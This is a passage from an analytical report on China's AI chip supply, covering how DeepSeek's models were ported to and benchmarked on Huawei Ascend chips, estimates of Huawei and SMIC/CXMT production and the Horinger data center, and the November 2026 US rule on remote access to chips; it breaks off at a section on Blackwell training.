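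### What a developer has to change

Developers usually write a model in PyTorch, an open-source library that works with many kinds of chips. PyTorch runs each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, using a kernel, a small program written for a particular type of chip. CUDA includes tools for writing kernels for Nvidia's chips and a large collection of finished ones, but Huawei's Ascend chips need their own kernels.

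If nobody has written a good kernel for an operation, PyTorch falls back on generic code, which can be extremely slow. AMD had this problem in April 2026 with V4 Pro, a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights. On release day, AMD's MI355X chip produced only one or two tokens per second for each user, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. About a month later, throughput on the same hardware was more than 100 times as high. Nearly all the gain came from replacing generic code with proper kernels.

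Kernels for Huawei's chips also have to fit an unusual design. An Ascend chip has one set of cores for multiplying matrices and another for simpler work such as adding or rescaling numbers, and each set can run its own code. The programmer has to divide the work between the two sets and keep both busy.

Differences in number formats also create work. V4 Pro stores the weights of its expert sub-networks as 4-bit numbers and uses 8-bit numbers in other parts. AMD could at first run only a version with 8 bits throughout, and getting the 4-bit experts to work brought one of its two largest gains. Huawei's older 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode. An operator can convert 8-bit weights to 16 bits, but the chip then has to read twice as much data, which would cut its top speed on DeepSeek's R1 from about 86 to 43 tokens per second for one user. Converting to 8-bit integers avoids this but may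 make the model less accurate. The 950DT suits V4's formats better than the H200, which has no 4-bit mode.

Large models also have to be split across many chips. In a model with experts, each token is sent to the chips that hold the experts it needs, and the results are sent back. DeepSeek calculated that overlapping this communication with the arithmetic could make this part of V4 Flash, the smaller V4 model, up to 1.92 times as fast. Shan and colleagues point out that a version that doesn't do this must therefore spend nearly half its time on communication. The best way to split a model depends on how many chips have fast links to each other, so a layout tuned for Nvidia's eight-chip servers or 72-chip racks needs reworking for Huawei's systems.

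Finally, developers have to find their mistakes. *ds4 ascend*, an independent project that moved V4 Flash to two Ascend devices, compares the devices' intermediate results with those of an ordinary processor to find where they differ. Its developers found that their program was discarding small weights it still needed and deleting a table while the chip was still reading it. They also added a setting that stops the program when an Ascend kernel is missing, so that it doesn't switch to the ordinary processor unnoticed.

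Nvidia makes mistakes of this kind too. One of its programs for running models was written for an internal width of 4,096 numbers, but V4 Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the error message without fixing the cause, and for more than a week the program produced corrupted answers under its default settings. Nvidia users could switch to other CUDA programs, which ran V4 Pro correctly from the first day, but Ascend users have fewer programs to choose from.

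### CANN and the translation layers

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, contains kernels, tools for writing them, software for communication between chips, and a compiler that arranges a model's operations into an efficient order. Some kernels combine communication and arithmetic in a single program, which helps reduce the delays in models that use experts. Huawei began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025 to attract developers.

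CANN has improved quickly. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only CUDA could run them properly on the first day. When V4 came out in April 2026, CANN could also run it properly on the first day, but AMD's software could not. This was a considerable achievement for Huawei because AMD has sold AI chips around the world for years, although Huawei had the advantage of working with DeepSeek before the release.

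Most companies would rather not write kernels, and translation layers can reduce that work. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, has a plugin that lets it run on Ascend chips. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025) shows that Huawei built its own inference engine on vLLM. *DeepLink Inference Extension* defines a common set of operations for several Chinese chips, passes each operation to the chipmaker's kernel and adjusts the inputs to fit, so a company can keep most of its existing code. But the layer cannot supply a kernel that the chipmaker has not written, or speed up a slow one.

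TileLang is an open-source programming language for writing the kernels themselves. Developers describe a calculation in general terms, and a compiler turns the description into code for the chip. DeepSeek says TileLang has "a simpler programming model" than CUDA, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026), a Reuters report. AMD's engineers used TileLang to replace the slow generic code for V4's attention calculations, which relate each token to earlier ones. They later switched to a version in another language while making further improvements, so a portable kernel may still need rewriting to perform best on a particular chip.

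These layers also need constant maintenance. According to vLLM Ascend's *Release note*, one update had to fix how the plugin uses Huawei's kernels that combine communication and arithmetic. The plugin's developers now use AI agents to help adapt it whenever vLLM changes. If agents keep getting better at this, switching to or from Huawei chips will take less work.

### From R1 to V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek's models ran on Huawei's chips, for inference only, soon after R1 made the company famous in January 2025. Huawei's developer site offered the models from February 4, according to Huawei Cloud Developer Alliance's *Deploy DeepSeek‑V3 on Ascend*. The guide includes a step for converting the weights.

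DeepSeek then tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, with encouragement from the Chinese authorities. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the attempt had failed, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and weaker software. The sources were anonymous, but their account fits DeepSeek's subsequent work with Huawei, which focused on inference.

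DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Shan and colleagues, and has served part of its paid traffic from Huawei hardware since the model's release. Huawei said its whole line of linked Ascend systems was "fully adapted" to V4 for inference, the South China Morning Post reported. The newspaper added that the most advanced Chinese models still depended on American chips for training.

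In the autumn DeepSeek began releasing its Ascend software for free. On September 30 it released kernels and communication software, developed with Huawei, for a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips. On October 20 it published DeepInfer, the program that runs its models for customers, with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). The December release added the Ascend code that DeepSeek uses in its own service.

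### How well V4.1 Flash runs on Ascend

DeepSeek published figures from two hours of live traffic on the 950DT with the December code, alongside figures for an unnamed rival product. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) reproduces both sets.

| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival | Ascend relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing prompts (tokens per second per card) | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
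| Writing answers (tokens per second per card) | 7,409 | 17,840 | 42% |
| Median wait for the first token (milliseconds) | 277 | 205 | 35% longer |
| Revenue per card per hour, at off-peak prices (yuan) | 117.9 | 318.1 | 37% |

The rival is probably a Blackwell chip such as the B200. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) infers this from the hardware that DeepInfer requires and says DeepSeek took the rival's figures from a public benchmark. The two chips' figures may therefore have been measured under different conditions. On paper, a 950DT has about 22% of a B200's 8-bit speed and half its memory bandwidth. Compared with what those specifications suggest, it did better at processing prompts and slightly worse at generating answers.

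DeepSeek said its service on Ascend was in the world's top tier for short delays and economy, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. The claim is fair for delays, since each user received about 138 tokens per second and a 72-millisecond difference in the wait for the first token is barely noticeable. It is harder to defend for output per card, because an operator would need two to three 950DTs to match one of the rival's chips.

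The figures also depend heavily on caching. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2% of them, as happens when a program resends a long conversation at every step, so only about 2,800 were new. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives a speed of 929,600 tokens per second per card, but this includes cached tokens. It is the 26,030 new tokens processed per second divided by 2.8%, the share of tokens that were not in the cache. A service whose users mostly submit new documents would have much longer waits.

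DeepSeek's figures leave out the H200. Shan and colleagues said in June that they planned to test it against Huawei's chips on V4. If the rival chip is a B200, scaling its results down to the H200's specifications suggests that the H200 would process roughly 34,000 prompt tokens per second and write roughly 10,700. The 950DT would reach about 70% to 75% of the H200's output. The H200's lack of a 4-bit mode might narrow the gap further.

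At the exchange rate that Reuters used in November, a 950DT earned about $18 an hour. If the chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, about seven weeks of continuous use would cover its price, not counting electricity, networking or other equipment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the company set its prices to recover the cost of equipment in ten months, according to *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026). The difference probably means that either the two hours in December were much more profitable than average or the full system costs several times as much as its chips.

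(An institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the record of the May meeting. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* noted in July that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it.)

The 950DT can make business sense in China despite its lower output. Sellers there offer Blackwell servers only unofficially, for more than 20 million yuan. If such a server holds eight chips, each chip costs about 2.5 million yuan and would take nearly 11 months of continuous use to pay for itself at the rival's rate of revenue. The 950DT might pay for itself within a few months, even if the complete system cost twice as much as the chip.

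It is unclear how much of DeepSeek's service runs on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes the traffic on them as substantial but gives no share. V4.1 Flash is also built for fast, cheap service, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the 950DT would run DeepSeek's largest models.

### Training on Chinese chips

A company can move inference to new chips gradually, by switching a tenth of its users, comparing the answers and switching them back if something goes wrong. But in a training run, thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks, and one failed chip can hold up all the others. Small arithmetic errors can also accumulate unnoticed in the model's weights.

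Training also needs kernels to calculate how each weight should change. DeepSeek wrote many of its own for V4 so that the same calculation always gives exactly the same result, which makes training more stable and faults easier to trace. It would need equivalent kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips before it could train the same way on them.

A few developers say they have trained models entirely on Chinese chips:

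- China Telecom announced a model with a trillion weights in 2024.
- Huawei said in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips.
- Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, said in January 2026 that it had used Ascend chips for all the training of GLM-Image, an image generator with about 16 billion weights.

Huawei's Pangu is the most informative of these models because Huawei compared it with R1, a leading Chinese model that DeepSeek had released a few months earlier. Huawei said the two had similar results. Chinese chips could therefore train a good large model by 2025, at least when the chipmaker's own engineers did the work. But V4 Pro has more than twice as many weights as Pangu, and Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm, said in September 2026 that the largest models had reached 5 trillion weights.

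Liao also said that software had been the first obstacle to training on Ascend, according to 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). Liao said the gap with CUDA had narrowed greatly over the previous 18 months because leading AI developers now write large, specialized kernels in newer languages and rely less on Nvidia's ready-made ones. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, made a similar argument to new employees, according to *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026).

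Both work for Huawei, but Liang, a customer, seems to agree. He says that the software for Chinese chips is not a problem and that the bottleneck is production, according to 凤凰网's record of the May meeting, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). CANN's performance when V4 came out supports his view of the software for inference. For training, the best evidence would be a leading model trained entirely on Ascend by an independent developer.

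DeepSeek may try again soon. Liang told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority and that Huawei might start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports that DeepSeek has the computing power of about 20,000 Nvidia H100s. Matching that at 16 bits would take about 40,000 950DTs, an eighth of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

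### Could DeepSeek go back to Nvidia?

DeepSeek's experience supports part of the argument that each month without Nvidia's hardware makes China's move to domestic chips harder to reverse. The company has already written and tested its kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, and it can design its next model to suit those chips, as it partly did with V4.

By publishing its code, DeepSeek has also lowered the cost of adapting models to Ascend for other developers. They had previously faced high barriers and slow returns, Chu (2026) writes in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the state-run Global Times. A smaller company can now start from software that already serves paying customers.

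DeepInfer supports Nvidia's chips as well as Huawei's, and DeepSeek plans to publish the code for its future models there, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer，兼容英伟达与昇腾，为V4.1 Flash提供高吞吐低延迟服务* (2026). DeepSeek could therefore start using new Nvidia chips quickly if it were allowed to buy them. Other companies would not have to rely on DeepSeek to run its models on Nvidia chips, because open-source developers around the world made V4 run on CUDA the day it came out.

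The argument is stronger for companies that cannot afford to support two kinds of chips. An AI infrastructure engineer told 凤凰网 that adapting models closely to a particular chip greatly increases the workload. A small developer that moves to Ascend may let its CUDA code fall out of date and lose the engineers who understood it. After a few years, returning to Nvidia could cost as much as leaving did. The largest companies, which would buy most of the H200s, can afford to support both.

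The H200 will also lose some of its advantage, even with companies that never stopped using CUDA, as developers write more of their new software for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Nvidia version of DeepInfer, for example, requires a Blackwell chip, so a company with H200s would have to adapt the code or use another program, such as vLLM, which added support for V4 on Hopper chips after the release.

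## Huawei's Horinger data center and the limits on Chinese chip supply

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that production was the bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of how severe that bottleneck is. On November 6, 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the site had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei can get electricity in Inner Mongolia, but its chips are weaker than Nvidia's and its suppliers cannot make enough of them.

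### How Epoch AI made the estimate

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI inferred what the buildings contain from the outside, starting with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units show roughly how much power the servers can draw. Satellite images show nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers and probably hold no powerful AI chips, so Epoch AI left them out. It estimated the capacity of the other four finished buildings at 286 megawatts.

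The images also suggest which buildings are running. One shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower, and in others the cooling fans have colored ghost images, a sign that they were turning. Three of the four buildings were operating by August, and Epoch AI expects the last to start in December.

To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI assumed that Huawei filled each building with the models it had been selling four months earlier. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Epoch AI then converted these counts into H100-equivalents, a unit that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses. The unit is a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, so an H200, which has the same peak speed, counts as one. Epoch AI counts a 910C as 0.76, based on its 16-bit speed.

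The result for Horinger is 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives the American site 1,112,000, about 14 times as many.

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. Satellite images show cooling equipment but not servers, so a half-empty building could look much like a full one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows for this by multiplying capacity by about 76%, the reported share of occupied racks in the Horinger New Area. But that figure covers the whole area, so Huawei's AI buildings may be fuller or emptier.

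The broad comparison does not depend on this one site. Epoch AI searched China's main data center regions and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that one of them, also in Inner Mongolia, has 123,000 H100-equivalents, only 11% of Colossus 2's total.

### Power is easier to find than chips

Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts for its computers, 5.6 times Horinger's roughly 170. It also gets about 1,180 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with 480 at Horinger, mostly because Nvidia's chips do more computation per watt. Multiplying the two ratios gives the 14-fold gap in computing capacity.

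Power therefore accounts for the larger part of the gap on paper, but Horinger draws less mainly because Huawei has installed fewer chips there. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes the vast expansion of China's power supply as the country's main advantage over the United States. SpaceX's AI business, by contrast, put gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi to power Colossus 2 quickly.

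Matching Colossus 2 with 910Cs would take about 1.46 million chips and 2,300 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold only 907,000 of these chips by the end of March 2026. Even if Huawei had put all of them in Horinger, it would have been more than half a million short.

Other Chinese developers are building data centers faster than Huawei can supply the chips. Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, has finished a one-gigawatt data center for Chinese chips and switched on part of it, Tom's Hardware reports. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, filling it would take about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's estimated production for 2026. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make.

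Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2, which it released in June, entirely on Ascend chips. Within a week of its release, the model topped the rankings of models with published weights. If the report is right, an independent developer has now trained a leading model on Ascend, as Huawei had done with Pangu. For such a company, the number of chips it can get may now matter more than how suitable they are for training.

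Horinger is unlikely to catch up with Colossus 2 soon. Its next building should open in early 2028 with room for 100,000 Ascend 950s, bringing the site to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have 1.8 million by early 2027.

### Making processors without the newest machines

Huawei designs its chips but depends on SMIC, a Shanghai company, to make them. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC is the only manufacturer in China with a 7-nanometer-class process. Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, has moved several generations beyond that.

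A factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer with light, a step called lithography, and then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine lines in one exposure. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC uses older equipment and exposes the finest layers several times. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error.

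TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a Chinese industry column with few named sources, puts the resulting cost per wafer at 40% to 50% above TSMC's. It also reports that each wafer takes two to three times as long to make, and that the yield, the share of dies that work, was just over 50% in 2025. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that SMIC's newer N+3 process packs transistors more densely, though the chips remain much less efficient than foreign ones.

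Yield also falls sharply as dies get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone processor with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimeter die would have a yield of only 12%.

The same formula gives a yield of 18% for the 910C's dies, which measure 665 square millimeters, and 35% for the 950's, which measure 400. A standard wafer fits about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. Since each accelerator needs two working dies, a wafer would provide about seven 910Cs or 25 of the 950 series. These yields are only illustrations, but they show why Huawei might accept slower chips to get more of them from SMIC.

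Huawei also has to share SMIC's 7nm production line with other chipmakers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the lack of factory space as a more immediate constraint than chip design. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and the company told customers to expect higher prices.

SMIC's record revenue is weaker evidence about AI accelerators, because Chinese manufacturers earn much of their money from older types of chips. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, says the gap remains in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the most advanced processes. When SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, explained the strong third quarter, the AI-related products he mentioned were supporting parts such as memory and controller chips.

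### The stock of foreign parts

Huawei got around these limits for a time by using parts from abroad. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), by the American research institute RAND, reports that TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei, which ordered them through a Chinese proxy company in breach of export restrictions. RAND estimated that the dies had the combined computing power of about a million H100s.

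Huawei has probably used much of that stock. By the end of March it had sold 907,000 910Cs, which have two dies each, and 600,000 910Bs, which have one, for a total of about 2.4 million dies. If Huawei lost a fifth of its dies during packaging, when it joins the processor and memory, it would have used 3 million. But SMIC made some of these dies, so Huawei may still have some from Taiwan.

The stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is easier to trace. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks, mostly from South Korea's Samsung, before US controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024. Its calculation for Huawei runs as follows:

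1. Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. It made 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which together contain about 6.1 million stacks.
3. A fifth of the chips failed in packaging, so Huawei actually used about 7.6 million stacks.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same packaging losses.

Epoch AI assumes the 80% share and the packaging losses. It estimates that smuggled memory let Huawei save enough of the stock to make another 150,000 chips in 2026, and expects Huawei to use up the rest this year. After that, Huawei will need Chinese memory or more smuggled memory.

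### CXMT's attempt to make HBM

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of working memory for computers, is trying to replace the Korean supply. It has to make memory dies, cut thousands of tiny vertical channels through each one, fill the channels with metal and stack the dies so that the channels line up, and one bad die can ruin the whole stack.

At the end of August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory used in Nvidia's H200. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing the memory and hoped to use it in products as early as 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*.

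Two months later, according to ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026), Reuters reported that CXMT would go ahead with production even though little more than 20% of its output was usable. About 30% of the dies work, and about 70% of the output survives stacking and assembly, which leaves 21%. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) adds that the stacks have eight layers and perform more like the older HBM3. CXMT expected to begin mass production at the end of 2026.

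A manufacturer would not normally start mass production with such a low yield. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, attributes the decision to China's memory shortage and notes that CXMT also faces restrictions on importing critical equipment. These controls have gaps. Epoch AI lists machines for etching the vertical channels as controlled when they come from the American company Lam Research, but not when they come from its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. Most die-bonding machines are not controlled either.

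Huawei sells the 950DT's memory under its own name and has not said who makes it. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Epoch AI assumes that most of Huawei's HBM comes from CXMT and a smaller company, XMC. If these companies have made less than Epoch AI assumes, Huawei has either built fewer 950DTs or relied more on smuggled memory.

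### From wafers to accelerators

The rough calculation in the table shows why memory is a tighter limit than processors. It covers a year's production of processor and memory dies for the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT. Each chip needs two processor dies and 32 memory dies, in four stacks of eight.

| Step | Processors from SMIC | Memory from CXMT and XMC |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month for Huawei's chips | 5,000 (assumed) | 8,000 (assumed) |
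| Dies per wafer | 143 | 530 (for an assumed 120 square millimeters each) |
| Yield | 50% (TMTPost's figure for 2025) | 21% (Reuters' figures for CXMT) |
| Good dies per year | 4.3 million | 10.7 million |
| Dies per accelerator | 2 | 32 |
| Accelerators before packaging | 2.1 million | 330,000 |
| Accelerators if 80% survive packaging | 1.7 million | 270,000 |

TMTPost says that Huawei gets 15,000 wafers a month from SMIC's older N+2 process. The table is based on the assumption that the equivalent of a third of them is available for the Ascend 950, which uses N+3, and that the rest go to phone and server processors. The memory figure is based on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT's wafer starts for HBM would rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It also allows for Huawei's share of the output and for the five months that Epoch AI thinks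 a wafer takes to become a finished chip.

With these inputs, Huawei would have processors for 1.7 million accelerators but Chinese HBM for only 270,000. Even if SMIC's yield fell to 35%, SMIC could supply processors for 1.2 million. Huawei can use some of the surplus processors in the 950PR, which has slower memory that CXMT can make in large quantities. That is probably why Huawei designed two versions of the same chip.

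The calculation also raises doubts about TMTPost's estimate that SMIC's N+2 line can make 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for 4.2 million. If the line met its target of 70,000 wafers a month, that would be only about three AI chips per wafer. Either most of the wafers are for other products, or the figures are not comparable.

### Production in 2026 and 2027

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026.

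| Chip | Estimated production in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips would use Chinese HBM. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain because Epoch AI inferred it from jumps in two memory distributors' revenue. The total is better supported, since The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. IDC's count of 572,000 for the first half is compatible with that total, but Huawei would have to ship over 60% more in the second half than in the first.

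Together, these Huawei chips would provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) therefore puts Huawei's output at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

Huawei's output could fall in 2027 even as CXMT expands. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of that year. If the yield stayed at 21% and Huawei received 70% of the output, as Epoch AI assumes, the calculation above would give about 890,000 more 950DTs, or 440,000 H100-equivalents. The newer 960DT is twice as fast but needs three times as much memory, so the same HBM would give only about 300,000 H100-equivalents if Huawei used it for that chip.

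Another 750,000 950PRs would raise the total to between 650,000 and 830,000, slightly less than in 2026, because the foreign stock would be gone. If CXMT's yield rose to 40%, the total would be between 900,000 and 1.2 million. Smuggled memory would add to either total.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that Huawei's output will be 2% of Nvidia's in 2027, so a 25-fold increase would bring it to half. CFR therefore overstates the gap when it says that even a hundredfold increase in production by that year would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. Still, a 25-fold increase is far more than SMIC and CXMT could manage.

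### Sold out in August

The shortage was already affecting buyers when the first sizeable batches of H200s arrived. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported on August 28 that the chip was no longer available and that domestic products still could not fully replace the H200. Three weeks later, Shilov reported that Huawei had shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply.

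The 910C might have sold out partly because Huawei was replacing it with the 950 series. But Huawei did not have enough of the newer chips either. If the 256,000-card cluster that Huawei was deploying uses only 950DTs, the cluster and DeepSeek's 160,000 950DTs would total 416,000 chips, about 100,000 more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

The shortage also affected which Chinese companies won orders. TMTPost reports that ByteDance bought from Iluvatar CoreX, a small chipmaker, when Huawei could not deliver and Cambricon had only just resumed supply. An industry insider told TMTPost that Iluvatar won the order because it was the only one with chips in stock.

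The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November had about two thirds as much computing power as Huawei's estimated output for the whole year.

### Chinese and American totals

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce. Its estimate for Huawei therefore implies total Chinese production of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

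| | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 910Bs and 910Cs sold by March 2026 | 0.9 million | Epoch AI's sales estimates, counting a 910B as half a 910C |
| All Chinese chipmakers' production in 2026 | 1.1 million | Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, divided by 80% |
| Foreign chips that Chinese companies use remotely, 2026 | 1 million | South China Morning Post |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1.1 million | Epoch AI |
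| Nvidia's production in 2026 | 23 million | Epoch AI |

China's chipmakers together will produce about as much computing power this year as SpaceX has in one data center. Even if only half of Nvidia's 2026 output went to the United States, American data centers would gain 11.5 million H100-equivalents, about ten times Chinese production. That figure excludes the AI chips Google designs for itself.

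Chinese companies supplement domestic chips with Nvidia chips, some in China and others rented abroad. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the rented capacity could grow from 1 million H100-equivalents this year to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If so, it would grow much faster than domestic production.

These comparisons use peak speeds, which favor Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would supply about 1% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2028 but 3.2% as much memory bandwidth.

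### Could Chinese production catch up?

Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cites industry observers who predict much greater breakthroughs across the supply chain over the next three years, in chip design, equipment, packaging and materials. They consider the move to domestic chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls.

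The best evidence for this view is the memory supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese manufacturers can supply to Huawei, but the ratio should fall to 11 by 2028. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be starting 100,000 HBM wafers a month by then. The yield could also rise quickly from such a low level, which would increase memory output without new factories.

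Processors would then become the tighter limit. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5 to 7 nanometers until at least 2030, because China probably won't have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before then. Meanwhile, Nvidia's chips will do 2.7 times as many calculations per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2026, and 9 times as many in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

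In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, Chinese companies expand HBM production 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. But China does not have to match Nvidia's worldwide sales to supply its own companies, and 12 million would be more than half of Nvidia's output in 2026.

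The Chinese government's reported target is lower. The industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026), an article on a minor news site. That equals about 10 million H100s if the target counts 16-bit operations, or about 5 million if it counts 8-bit operations. Even 10 million H100s would give China less computing power in 2030 than Nvidia is producing in 2026.

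## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

The South China Morning Post reports that Chinese companies are remotely using about 1 million H100-equivalents of foreign computing power in 2026, nearly as much as all of China's chipmakers will produce this year. Southeast Asian data centers supply an important part of it, using Nvidia chips that Washington does not license for China. In November the US government issued a rule to restrict this remote access.

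### How the renting worked

A Chinese company can train a model on chips in a data center abroad. Its engineers send the program and training data there, control the run from their own offices and download the finished weights. The data center's operator owns the chips, which never enter China.

A Malaysian or Singaporean operator could buy Blackwell chips and rent them to a Chinese company, but the operator itself had to be non-Chinese. BIS explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to another country. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that data centers that had received chips without the required license could keep using them until further notice.

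The best-known operator is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia (*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). US authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which it denies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That is five times Nvidia's revenue from licensed Hopper sales to China in its best quarter for the H200.

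Megaspeed was part of a larger business. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) cites a November Wall Street Journal report that giant Malaysian data centers had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the US government chose most of this system, and for good reasons.

A million H100-equivalents is about 400,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. At the efficiency of SpaceX's Colossus 2, they would draw about 850 megawatts, a little less than Colossus 2 draws.

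### Did leading Chinese models train on Blackwell chips?

Chinese developers could use Blackwell chips by renting them abroad or buying smuggled ones. There is good evidence that they used restricted Nvidia chips on a large scale, but much less evidence that any particular model was trained on Blackwell chips.

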